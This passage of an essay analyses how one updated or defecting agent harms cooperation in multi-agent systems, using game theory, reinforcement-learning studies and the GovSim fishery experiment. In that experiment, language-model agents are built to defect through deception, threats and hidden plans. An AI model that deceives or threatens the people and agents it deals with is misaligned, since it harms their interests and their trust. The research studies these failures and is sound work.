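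These repairs work best for brief mistakes, but a partial change may last. If A defects in every round from now on, no strategy of B's can restore the joint reward of 6. The joint reward per round is 2 if B plays strict tit-for-tat, 3 if it plays the generous version, and 5 if it always cooperates. A company that owned both robots might therefore want B to keep cooperating with a broken A until a mechanic arrives. If a different firm owned B, it would not want that, and if A's owner has chosen to defect, B's cooperation only rewards that choice. B would have to infer whether A is faulty or defecting deliberately before deciding how to respond.

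### A partner that keeps switching

So far, each robot has known exactly what the other did in each round. On a real floor, a robot might see only that its partner is driving towards a pallet, and the partner may take many such actions before it has clearly cooperated or defected. Wang, Hao and colleagues adapted tit-for-tat to this kind of setting in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018).

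Before their agent meets any others, the researchers train one cooperative policy and one defecting policy for it, and blend the two to get every degree of cooperation in between. They also train a neural network to estimate another agent's degree of cooperation from a sequence of recent observations. During play, the agent continually estimates its partner's degree of cooperation and behaves slightly more cooperatively than that. This lets two agents that start out defecting work up to cooperation. When both agents used the method, they reached full cooperation from every starting combination of policies the researchers tried.

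In one of the test games, two agents collect an apple and a pear. The blue agent earns 1 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, the red agent has the opposite preference, and each step subtracts 0.01 from an agent's reward. A cooperative agent takes only the fruit it prefers, while a defecting agent also takes the other fruit whenever the reward exceeds the penalty for the steps needed to reach it.

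In the switching experiment, the partner switched between cooperating and defecting policies every 110 episodes without announcement. The adaptive agent earned more on average than an agent that always cooperated, so it avoided some of the exploitation. The two agents' joint reward was also higher than when the agent always defected, so it took at least some of the chances to cooperate. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering game, where defection means using the beam.

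The agent needed several episodes to recognise a switch, and its estimates were less accurate when the partner switched more often. By the time the agent adjusted, the partner might have switched back. Some of this delay is deliberate. In the gathering game, each new reading counts for only 2% of the running estimate, so that one misleading reading doesn't set off retaliation. But at that weight, the estimate needs about 34 readings to close half the gap after a real switch, even if they are all correct. Generous tit-for-tat involves the same compromise, because tolerating mistakes also delays punishment for defection.

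This experiment comes closer than anything in Phan's dissertation to showing a partial change that leads to mutual defection. One agent changes, the other notices and moves towards defection, and cooperation can resume when the first agent changes back. However, the partner follows a timetable and doesn't react to the adaptive agent. In the tit-for-tat example, the trouble came from A retaliating against B's retaliation, which can't happen here. The experiment also compares the adaptive agent with fixed cooperators and defectors, not with a pair in which nobody switched, so it doesn't show how much the switches reduced joint reward.

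### Learners that defect without any change

Comparison with unchanged pairs is important because learning agents often fail to cooperate anyway. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from 100 random starting points. Although nobody had updated, attacked or broken any of the agents, only 8% of the pairs learned to cooperate with a plain policy gradient, in which each agent keeps adjusting its policy in whatever direction raises its own return.

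The researchers then tried *opponent-aware* learning, in which an agent also considers how its current policy will affect what its partner learns next. If A can anticipate that dumping pallets today will teach B to dump them too, A has a reason to hold back during training. Opponent-aware learning raised the share of cooperative pairs to 32%, or 37% when each agent also took account of its own future learning. When agents considered only their own future learning, the share stayed at 8%.

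In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the single round, plain learning led to cooperation in 27% of runs and opponent-aware learning in 42%. The outcome depends on the pair's starting policies, and each equilibrium has a *basin*, the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Opponent-aware learning enlarged the basin of the cooperative equilibrium, but most pairs still did not reach cooperation.

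Shcherbinin and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma with neural networks. All four methods they tested there ended in mutual defection in all 25 runs. Some agents cooperated briefly early on, while their policies were still nearly random, and then stopped. The researchers call this test uninformative for their hypothesis. It replaced a richer game they couldn't run, and they describe mutual defection as the equilibrium of this short version, in which the agents have no memory or communication. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether opponent-aware learning works, but it is a reminder that two agents can cooperate at first and then defect even when nothing has malfunctioned.

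Exploration can also undermine cooperation. Learning agents have to try actions that don't currently look best, and a neighbour that sees only the last move can't tell such a trial from a deliberate defection. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours, and all learned through a single shared neural network. After 95,000 steps of training, the researchers switched learning off and measured cooperation over another 5,000.

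The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the decline was worse when the rewards favoured defection more strongly. The network's estimates of future reward stayed within bounds and stabilised, so checking only for convergence would not have revealed a problem. But the difference between its estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank almost to nothing.

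Weng and Lee attribute the decline largely to the shared network, which has to learn from the conflicting experiences of all 900 agents. The evidence is mixed. When they divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, heavy exploration did less additional damage, but the groups cooperated much less to begin with. The researchers had to set the threshold for a collapse at 15% cooperation for the groups, compared with 55% for the fully shared network. When they told the agents both how much exploration was going on and how far training had progressed, cooperation held steady, and even rose slightly, as exploration increased.

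An engineer might update one agent in each of 100 pairs, train all the pairs from scratch with a plain policy gradient, and find that only five pairs cooperate. That would not be strong evidence against the update. In Shcherbinin and colleagues' experiment, only eight of 100 pairs cooperated without any update, and the 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% includes 5%.

To show that the update caused a loss of cooperation, the engineer would need pairs that already cooperate. The engineer should then make two copies of each pair with the same weights, apply the update to only one copy, and run both for the same number of rounds. Shcherbinin and colleagues use a similar design to compare learning methods, giving each method the same set of random seeds. In the equation for direct loss and response effect, J₀ should come from the copy without the update, at the same point in the run as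 the updated copy, rather than from before the update.

Fixed strategies need the same control if the agents make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat robots each make a mistake on one move in a thousand on average, there is an 86% chance of at least one mistake in their first 1,000 rounds. If the operator installs an update in round 1,000 and then finds the robots retaliating against each other, the retaliation may well have started before the update.

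## One defector in a group that shares a resource

When two robots keep dumping pallets on each other, the harm stays between them. In a larger group that shares a resource, such as fishing crews on the same lake, it is harder to retaliate against only the defector. A crew that overfishes to punish another crew also leaves fewer fish for those that did nothing wrong.

One defector can ruin the group through *depletion*, taking so much that the shared resource runs out even though everyone else behaves as before. It can also set off an *unravelling*, in which the resource could have survived the defector but the others respond by taking more too. The two need different remedies. On a fishing lake, for example, a cap on each boat's catch prevents depletion by one boat, but it won't stop an unravelling if the boats can empty the lake together while each stays within its cap.

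### A stock of 100

Five boats share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each boat takes 10 tonnes per round, and whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of 100. The remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100, so the boats can keep fishing at this rate forever.

Then one boat starts taking 20.

| Round | Stock at the start | Total the boats want | Left over | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
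| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is fully depleted in round 3, although four of the five boats never changed their catch. If the defector took 12 tonnes instead of 20, the fish would still run out, but in round 5. This is because the boats were already taking everything that could grow back, and each round's shortfall makes the next one bigger.

The other four can save the lake by taking 7.5 tonnes each, which brings the total back to 50. But then the defector gets 20 tonnes per round for as long as it likes, while the boats that cooperated each give up 2.5. Each of the four would also prefer the other three to make the cuts. If one of them refuses and keeps taking 10, the remaining three have to go down to about 6.7 each.

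How soon the four notice the defection also matters. If they notice after the first round, the stock is down to 80 tonnes. They can take 2.5 tonnes each for one round, which lets the stock recover to 100, and 7.5 each after that. If they notice after two rounds, the stock is down to 40 tonnes. They would then have to stop fishing entirely just to keep it at 40, because the defector's 20 tonnes is as much as can grow back.

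The next table shows each boat's total catch over 12 rounds. When the boats try to catch more fish than there are, each gets a share in proportion to what it tried to catch.

| What the other four do | Defector | Each other boat | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defects | – | 120 | 600 |
| Keep taking 10 | 53 | 27 | 160 |
| Take 20 from round 2 | 36 | 26 | 140 |
| Take 2.5 in round 2, then 7.5 | 240 | 87.5 | 590 |

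The direct loss over the 12 rounds is 440 tonnes. The response effect is only −20 tonnes if the others retaliate, but +430 tonnes if they cut back. Nearly all of the loss here comes from the defector, whereas three quarters of the loss in the tit-for-tat example came from the partner's reaction. Even so, only the others' reaction could have prevented the loss here.

### When the stock could have survived

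The result changes if the boats start out more cautious. Suppose each takes 7.5 tonnes, or 37.5 in total, which leaves the lake some slack. If one boat then goes up to 20, the group's catch rises by 12.5 tonnes to exactly 50, and the stock still recovers every round. But if the other four see this and decide to take 20 as well, the five boats empty the lake in a single round, and the damage comes entirely from the other boats' reaction.

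Holding the others' behaviour fixed shows whether depletion or the others' reaction causes a collapse. If the resource still runs out, the cause is depletion. If it survives, any collapse that happens when the others can change their behaviour must come from their reaction.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports average rewards per time step for a two-agent version of Harvest, a standard simulation in which agents gather apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. Cooperators sometimes wait for apples to regrow and never stun each other, whereas defectors stun the other agent and harvest freely.

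| | Defector's reward | Cooperator's reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | – | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One defects | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Both defect | 0.06 | – | 0.12 |

A single defector raises the joint reward from 0.6 to 0.89, presumably because one agent harvesting alone doesn't exhaust the apples. In this small game, the joint reward falls only when the second agent reacts by defecting too, which brings it down to 0.12.

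*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* says these numbers confirm that Harvest can represent a prisoner's dilemma. The rewards are in the right order, but they don't meet one of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, which is that mutual cooperation should give agents more reward than taking turns exploiting each other. Two agents that took turns would average about 0.45 each, compared with 0.3 for cooperating. So with only two agents, one defector in Harvest takes an unfair share but doesn't reduce the total reward.

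### Four language models and a fishery

The most direct experiment on a single defector in a commons is in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), which ran groups of four language-model agents in a simulation called GovSim. Each round, the agents negotiate in plain language and then decide how much of a shared resource to use. The resource can be a fishery, a pasture for sheep, or an environment that absorbs pollution. A run lasts at most 12 rounds and ends early if the resource runs out.

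In the test runs, one of the four agents was uncooperative in one of six ways:

- *Greedy exploitation*: it takes more than its fair share.
- *Strategic deception*: it promises restraint and plans to break the promise.
- *Threat*: it demands a large share and threatens to destroy the resource if anyone objects.
- *Punishment*: it imposes costs on agents that break the rules, even at its own expense.
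- *First-mover advantage*: it takes a lot early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
- *Panic buying*: it defects early because it fears that the others will.

Before each run, a language model wrote five complete plans for the defector, each with a catch and a message for every round. Further steps removed plans that broke the rules, scored the rest on how well they matched the intended behaviour, how profitable and persuasive they were, and how hard they were to detect, then picked the best. After every round, another step adjusted the plan to what the other agents had said and done. Human annotators recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample runs.

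In each cell below, the first figure is for groups with no defector, and the second is the average over the six kinds of defector.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 20% | 12 → 6.0 | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 0% | 12 → 5.2 | 0% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% → 0% | 10 → 3.5 | 8% → 63% |
| Mistral Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24% → 31% |
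| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% → 0% | 8 → 2.0 | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 0% | 1 → 1 | 43% → 80% |

Overuse is the percentage of all the agents' withdrawals that exceeded a sustainable level.

Groups of agents running on the two GPT models had never lost the resource, but once a single member defected, they lost it in at least 80% of runs. The average amount each agent collected fell from 120 to 55 with GPT-5-mini and to 48 with GPT-4.1-mini.

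Only the GPT groups were perfectly stable without a defector, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their results as if this were true of cooperative groups in general. With the other four models, between 0% and 80% of the runs without a defector lasted the full 12 rounds. The Mistral 7B groups used up the resource in the first round whether or not anyone was told to defect, so their results can't show how a defector affects survival. The paper also reports that survival time dropped by 50% to 83% across models, but its own figures show no drop for Mistral 7B and a drop of about 31% for Mistral Large. As with the learning agents in the previous section, a group that fails anyway is a poor test of what one changed member can do.

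In the fishery with GPT-4.1-mini, how long the fish lasted also depended on the kind of defection. Greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage ended runs fastest, followed by threats and panic buying, then deception and punishment. Punishment is mild because the agent cooperates until another agent takes too much. The threat was the only kind of defection the researchers tested in all three settings, and it cut a combined score for the health of the system by at least 80% in each.

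The defector did less harm when it was designed less carefully. With only the first step of the design procedure, which wrote a single plan, the health score fell to about 51% of its normal value, compared with about 16% with the full procedure. We should therefore be cautious about applying the main results to an agent that defects because of a bad update, since it wouldn't have a scoring system that picks the most persuasive excuse for its behaviour. The defector also had its instructions from the first round, so the experiment compares groups with and without a defector but doesn't test what happens when a member of a cooperative group starts defecting partway through.

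### Did the others stop cooperating?

These results don't clearly distinguish depletion from unravelling because the paper doesn't report separate catches for the three agents that weren't instructed to defect.

If only the defector exceeded the sustainable level, overuse could be at most 25%, since the defector makes a quarter of the withdrawals. Overuse reached 34% with GPT-4.1-mini, so at least one other agent must have done so too at times. This does not by itself show that the others had given up on cooperation.

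However, an agent can start overusing without changing what it takes. Suppose the fishery follows the same rule as the lake above, and the sustainable level is an equal share of what can grow back. The cooperative GPT agents each averaged 10 tonnes per round. If three agents keep taking 10 while the fourth takes 25, as in one of the greedy plans, the stock falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and runs out in round 4. From round 3, even 10 tonnes is too much, so the three steady agents also count as overusers. Overuse in this run would be 62.5% without any unravelling.

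In the same calculation, the agents collect about 49 tonnes each on average, close to the 48 that Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1-mini. If the other three had copied the defector from round 2, the average would have been 36. The measured figure fits depletion better than unravelling, but this is weak evidence because it averages over six behaviours, some much gentler than taking 25 tonnes every round.

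If this picture is right, the three agents could have saved the fishery with a surprisingly small change, cutting their catch from 10 tonnes to about 8.3. They could talk to each other every round, and the greedy agent's instructions told it to be openly selfish. The group would then have failed because the others kept behaving as before for too long, which is almost the opposite of mutual defection.

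Punishment works differently. In the sample plan, the punishing agent takes at most 8 tonnes until somebody takes more than 8, and then takes 40 in every remaining round. This is the grim trigger strategy applied to a commons. The plan includes a prediction that another agent will take 15 tonnes in round 7. Under the lake's rule, the fishery could survive this indefinitely, because 15 plus three catches of 8 is only 39. The punishment raises the total to about 71, and the fish run out in the following round. The reaction causes all the damage, as it did among the cautious boats.

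A cleaner experiment would replace the three ordinary agents with scripts that always take what those agents took in the cooperative runs. If the resource lasted with the scripts but not with the real agents, the real agents' reactions would be the cause. If it ran out at the same time in both cases, their reactions would not be the cause.

The experiment suggests that defection was bad for the defector too. With GPT-4.1-mini, the defector's presence raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality in what the agents collected, from 0 to 0.3. If the other three agents collected equal amounts, the defector collected roughly 105 tonnes and each of the others 29. The defector collected far more than the others, but probably less than the 120 tonnes it would have collected by cooperating.

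### Leaving the defector out

Some groups keep cooperating around a defector. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) introduces a learning method in which each agent gradually mixes its own losses with those of the others. Each agent starts with almost all the weight on its own loss. It changes the mixture when its loss is rising and otherwise keeps it, a rule the researchers describe as a generalisation of win-stay, lose-shift.

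They also proved what happens when some agents refuse to take part. The proof concerns a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses separately how much to cooperate with each of the others. Each player would like to defect against all the others while they cooperate with it and defect against each other.

We can use the researchers' formulas to work out the losses for five players in their standard setting. If all five cooperate as well as possible, each has a loss of 3.2. If all five defect, each has a loss of 4. If one always defects and the other four use D3C, the four stop cooperating with the defector but continue to cooperate among themselves. Each of the four then has a loss of 3.25, slightly more than under full cooperation, and the defector has a loss of 4.75.

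The game has an odd feature that increases the defector's loss when the others cooperate. Without this, the defector's loss would be 4, still worse than the cooperators' 3.25. So the defector gains nothing, the shared resource is not depleted, and cooperation does not unravel.

The D3C result depends on the players being able to choose whom they cooperate with. Crews in a fishery can't, because a greedy crew can catch any fish that a cautious crew leaves in the water. The result therefore offers little reassurance about an open commons, but it does suggest a practical remedy, which is to find a way to exclude the defector.

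### Agents that break the protocol

The apple-gathering experiment in Phan's dissertation is closer to a true commons. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) gives its details and describes a protocol called MATE (mutual acknowledgment token exchange). In the largest test, 12 agents gather apples on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 0.01 for each step. It can also tag another agent with a beam, which freezes that agent for 25 of the 250 steps in an episode. If the agents pick every apple, no more grow.

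Agents using MATE reward or penalise each other after each step, in two phases:

1. If an agent's situation is at least as good as it had expected, it sends a token worth 1 point to every agent it can see, as a kind of thank-you.
2. Each recipient checks whether this token would be enough to keep its own situation from getting worse. If so, it sends back +1, and otherwise −1.

The agent then learns from the adjusted reward

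r + (highest token received) + (lowest reply received)

where r is what it earned from the environment. For example, an agent picks an apple and thanks two neighbours, and receives no tokens itself. One neighbour replies +1 and the other, which wanted that apple, replies −1. Only the lowest reply counts, so the agent learns from a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. A single unhappy neighbour is enough to cancel out the apple, and the happy one can't outvote it.

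In the 12-agent game, independent learners without the protocol improved at first and then grew more aggressive, tagging each other to get the apples for themselves. The better of the two MATE versions reached the highest total reward and sustained it.

The researchers then added one agent that broke the protocol in one of three ways. In the *complete* version, it neither sent nor answered tokens and learned only from its own apples. In the *request* version, it never sent thank-yous, so it received no replies, but it still answered other agents' tokens. In the *response* version, it sent thank-yous but ignored the replies. In every version, the agent avoided the penalties that the others' replies would have imposed.

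None of this lowered the total reward in the 12-agent harvest. In another game, four agents collect coins, and taking someone else's coin costs the owner 2 points. All three versions reduced the total reward in that game. The complete version reduced it the most, but even that group did better than one in which nobody used the protocol.

The agents that broke the protocol might have learned greedy behaviour, such as stripping the trees or tagging their neighbours, because they had no reason not to. Nobody told them to do it. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, an earlier version of the work, that such agents "defect from the protocol". The later version uses "deviate", which is more accurate because such an agent may still leave enough apples on the tree.

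The other agents also learned alongside the deviating one from the start, so they could adapt to it. To test a partial change, the researchers would have to train 12 agents with the full protocol, stop their training, and then replace one with an agent that harvests greedily.

Phan attributes part of the system's resilience to agents communicating only with neighbours they can see. That's plausible, but the two games differ in other ways. The deviating agent is one of 12 in the harvest and one of four in the coin game. Taking a coin also directly lowers its owner's score, whereas taking an apple doesn't directly lower anyone's. Testing a harvest with only four agents, or a coin game with local communication, would help show which difference matters.

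Messages can also get lost even when every agent follows the protocol. The researchers tested failure rates of up to 80% for each of the four steps in an exchange (sending the thank-you, receiving it, sending the reply and receiving the reply). At a rate of 10%, about two thirds of exchanges would get through all four steps. At 80%, only one in 625 would, so the agents would be learning almost without replies. Phan claims only "some degree of resilience" to such failures and to protocol defections.

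### People and language models with a greedy bot

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared how human groups and groups of GPT-4-based agents did when one member overharvested. The groups played another apple-gathering game, this one with six trees, and a tree disappeared for good once somebody took its last apple. Each group shared the trees with a bot that harvested unsustainably throughout.

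Each episode also had one, two or three sudden losses of apples, when each apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing. These combinations gave nine scenarios, which every group played in order of difficulty. Half the groups could communicate, people by short voice messages and language models by text.

The researchers scored each group on how many apples and trees were left, how equally the players shared the apples, and how long players had to wait between apples. They compared each measure over time with a common baseline and combined the results into one score. A score of 1 meant the group matched the baseline, and lower scores meant a loss of resilience.

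People scored higher than the language models across all nine scenarios, and their scores stayed fairly stable as conditions got worse. Communication helped them only a little. The language models' scores dropped sharply without communication. The models did better with it but still struggled when apple losses were both frequent and severe.

People and language models got apples about equally often. The researchers attribute the difference between them to people leaving the last apples on a tree, which the language models tended to take. If so, people were avoiding the one action that caused permanent damage rather than making large sacrifices to make up for the bot.

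The researchers also noticed that groups that could communicate shared apples slightly less equally. They suggest that players were working together to keep the bot away from the trees. If so, this would be the D3C solution applied to a commons, where players have to block the bot because they can't withhold cooperation from it.

All nine scenarios included both the bot and the random losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the damage the bot did. Everyone played the easy scenarios first, so practice may also explain why people still did so well in the hard ones. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap between people and today's models could be smaller or gone.

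### How one free rider spreads

People often cooperate only if others do, so one defector can lead a whole group to stop cooperating. In a hypothetical public goods game, five people each receive 10 tokens per round and can put any number into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally, so each token returns only 0.4 tokens to the person who contributed it. The group ends the round with 100 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 50 if nobody contributes.

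Suppose that one person in a group of five never contributes, and that each of the others gives what the other four players gave on average in the previous round. These four start at 10 tokens each, and their contributions fall by a quarter every round, to 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 and, after eight rounds, about 1. The free rider's missing contribution directly lowers the group's total by 10 tokens per round, and the others' gradual reaction eventually lowers it by another 40.

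If one of the four always gives 10 tokens, the other three settle at 5 each instead of sinking towards zero, and the group ends each round with 75. One person who refuses to retaliate can prevent half of the eventual loss. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that "resilient cooperators", who keep cooperating despite defection, help sustain cooperation among others.

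Jung and colleagues tested small open language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the pallet robots. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, often didn't retaliate when a partner exploited them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to go for short-term gains and let cooperation collapse. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several of the reasoning models reciprocate more.

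This is relevant when an operator upgrades only one agent in a group to a newer type of model, which is an ordinary change. Five agents that each play all the others earn a total of 60 points per round if they all cooperate.

| Response to one agent that always defects | Defector | Each other agent | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others keep cooperating | 20 | 9 | 56 |
| They defect only against the defector | 4 | 10 | 44 |
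| They defect against everyone | 4 | 4 | 20 |

If the upgraded agent behaves like the short-sighted reasoning models and the others behave like the passive ones, the group loses only 4 points but the upgraded agent takes a third of the total. An operator who looks only at that agent's score would think the upgrade was a great success. If the other agents are more retaliatory and can't tell who defected, they may end up defecting against everyone.

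Jung and colleagues' group experiment includes some of this uncertainty. Five agents play each other in matches of ten rounds, and between matches they see only how often agents in general cooperated or defected. But every group consists of copies of one model, some of them instructed to stay cooperative, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reasoning model joins a group of other models. The models they tested are also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

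### A new sender on a shared link

Internet traffic has the same problem. When several computers send data over one link, each uses a *congestion control* algorithm to decide how fast to send. Many older algorithms raise the sending rate gradually until packets are lost, then cut it sharply. Each sender relies on the others to slow down too.

BBR, an algorithm from Google, instead estimates the link's capacity and the packets' round-trip time. Its first version largely ignored lost packets, but later versions take them into account to some extent. An operator who switches one server to BBR may only want faster downloads, but the senders that share its links still run the old rule and slow down in response to any extra losses.

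For example, five senders might share a link of 100 megabits per second, each sending at 20. One switches to an algorithm that sends at 40 even when packets are lost. The others slow down until they share the remaining 60, or 15 each. The link still carries 100, so an engineer who monitors only the total would see nothing wrong. The other four senders have in effect made the same cut as the boats that went down to 7.5 tonnes, except that their software made it automatically, without anyone having to agree.

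If all five switched to this algorithm, they would try to send 200 over a link that carries 100, and half of their packets would be lost. Real senders rarely keep sending at the same rate despite such heavy losses. How much capacity a BBR sender takes from senders using older algorithms depends on its version, the number of competing senders, and how many packets the link's queue can hold.

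## Performance collapse in a team with a common goal

If one company owned all five boats on the lake and the crews split the catch equally, no crew would gain from overfishing while the others lost out. But each crew would still have to predict what the others would do, and a policy that works well with one set of partners can fail badly with another.

### Conventions that don't mix

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, trained pairs of simple learners on a game with the same rewards as the example of the two robots meeting in an aisle, 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. The pairs quickly learned to coordinate, with about half the pairs settling on one action and half on the other.

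Each of these pairs had learned a *convention*, a way of acting that works because everyone in the team follows it, although another would have worked just as well. If we mixed agents from different pairs, their conventions would match about half the time, so the mixed pairs would average 5 instead of 10. Testing agents with partners from another training run or version is called *cross-play*.

Agents that follow different conventions can incur a penalty as well as miss the reward. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, each agent has three actions. Both agents receive 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the middle one. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty, and every other combination gives 0. Suppose the penalty is −10 and half of the trained pairs use the first action while half use the third. Each original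 pair earns 10, but if the agents are re-paired at random, the new pairs average 0, because about half of them mismatch and receive the penalty.

Pairs that use the middle action earn only 2, but they still earn 2 if they swap partners with each other. So an operator who regularly moves robots between sites may be better off with a mediocre convention that all the robots share than with two excellent ones that conflict. With a penalty of −100, Claus and Boutilier expected learners to settle on the middle action almost every time, because random exploration makes the other two actions look much worse. They treated this as a failure of learning, which is correct if the partners never change.

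The card game Hanabi became a popular cross-play test because it rewards private conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can only give short hints about colour or number. One team might use a hint about red to mean "play your newest card", while another uses it to mean "discard". In early tests, around 2020, agents that came close to the maximum score of 25 with their training partners could score only a few points with agents from another run of the same algorithm. Shuffling the colours during training helps because agents then can't base a convention on one particular colour. In Overcooked, a game about cooks sharing a cramped kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves had similar trouble when they were paired with a person.

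Phan proposes testing teams with members from other training runs, partly because an update may replace some agents with newer versions. This is a sensible precaution, but a low score on such a cross-play test may exaggerate the danger of a routine update. A new version trained from the old one's weights may keep most of its conventions, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a version trained from scratch or bought from another supplier.

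### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game* shows what happens when one agent's update breaks a convention and its partner then adapts. Each agent chooses a, b or c, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents choose a and receive a shared reward of 11, the highest possible. An update then makes agent 1 choose b, and the reward falls to −30. If agent 2 responds by also choosing b, the reward rises to 7. The update's direct effect is −41, the effect of agent 2's response is +37, and the total change is −4.

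Agent 2's reaction recovers most of the loss here, because agent 2 can only help itself by helping the team. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the partner's reaction caused three quarters of the loss. The team cannot recover the rest because it can earn at most 7 while agent 1 chooses b.

Agent 2's adaptation also makes the update hard to undo. If the operator notices the drop from 11 to 7 and restores agent 1's old version, agent 1 chooses a while agent 2 chooses b, and the reward is −30 again. Both choosing b is a Nash equilibrium, so the operator has to restore both agents at the same time.

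The partner may also take a long time to adapt. Suppose agent 2 knows the rewards and predicts agent 1's next move from how often agent 1 has made each move in the past. If q is the share of past moves in which agent 1 chose b, and it chose a in all the others, agent 2 expects to earn

- 11 − 41q by choosing a,
- 37q − 30 by choosing b, and
- 0 by choosing c.

Agent 2 stops choosing a only when q exceeds 0.27, and it switches to b only when q exceeds 0.81. In between, it plays the safe action c. If the pair had chosen a for 1,000 rounds before the update, the team would earn −30 per round for 367 rounds, then 0 for 3,919 rounds, and then 7.

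Claus and Boutilier pointed out that beliefs based on long experience take a lot of contrary experience to overturn. Their first tests of shorter memories were promising. If agent 2 considered only the last ten moves, the team would spend three rounds at −30 and six at 0. But with a memory this short, three odd moves by agent 1 would make agent 2 abandon a good convention.

A team can also end up earning 7 without any update. While both agents still choose at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.3 from a, −7.7 from b and 3.7 from c. Agent 2 averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 from the same actions. Both therefore move towards c, where they earn 5. Agent 2 then learns that b earns 6 while agent 1 chooses c, and agent 1 follows it to b, where they earn 7 and stay. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in both independent and joint-action learners. An engineer who finds an updated pair earning 7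 therefore needs to check whether it ever earned 11.

Researchers still use the game as a test, for instance in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) and *QSIM* (2026). If both agents have been choosing b and one switches to a, the team earns −30. If agent 1 switches to c instead, the team earns 6, and if agent 2 does, it earns 0. The team's loss can therefore depend on which action the changed agent switches to, even when its partner keeps choosing the same action. *QSIM* incorrectly describes −30 as the result of any single deviation once both agents choose b.

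### How much can a small change cost?

In the climbing game, the update changed the agent's action every time. Many updates change an agent's behaviour only slightly, but even a small change might cause a large loss.

We can measure the size of a change by its *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in an agent's action probabilities. If a robot always kept right and now keeps left 1% of the time, the total variation is 0.01. Suppose that the change is at most e in every state, that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and that the other agents keep their policies. We can then limit the change in the return in three steps:

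1. The return that follows any action lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so replacing one action with another changes it by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ).
2. The update moves a probability of at most e from some actions to others, so its effect through a single step is at most 2eR_max/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may act differently at every step. Adding up the effects, with later ones discounted, multiplies the limit by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

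This gives

|U(π′) − U(π)| ≤ 2eR_max/(1 − γ)²

where π is the joint policy before the update and π′ the one after it.

With e = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the limit is 200. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so they could never change by more than 200 anyway, and the formula adds no guarantee.

A more careful argument gives a better answer. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1. We can picture two runs side by side, with and without the update, in which the agent takes the same action at each step with a probability of at least 1 − e. Until the first different action, the two runs are identical. At worst, a team that was earning 1 at every step earns nothing from that action onwards, so its expected return is

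(1 − e) + γ(1 − e)² + γ²(1 − e)³ + … = (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − e))

With the same numbers, that is 49.7 out of 100. The update can cost the team about half its return, but no more.

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Limit from the simple formula | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 909.9 |

In all three rows, the agent acts differently at most 1% of the time. Over a long enough horizon, even this small change can eliminate nearly all of a team's performance.

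These losses occur only in an environment where one wrong action does permanent damage, such as a pile-up that blocks the only aisle until someone comes to clear it. If the robots lose the reward for one meeting and then carry on, a 1% change reduces the reward by about 1% at any discount factor. Whether the team can recover from a mistake is therefore at least as important in judging an update as how often the agent will act differently.

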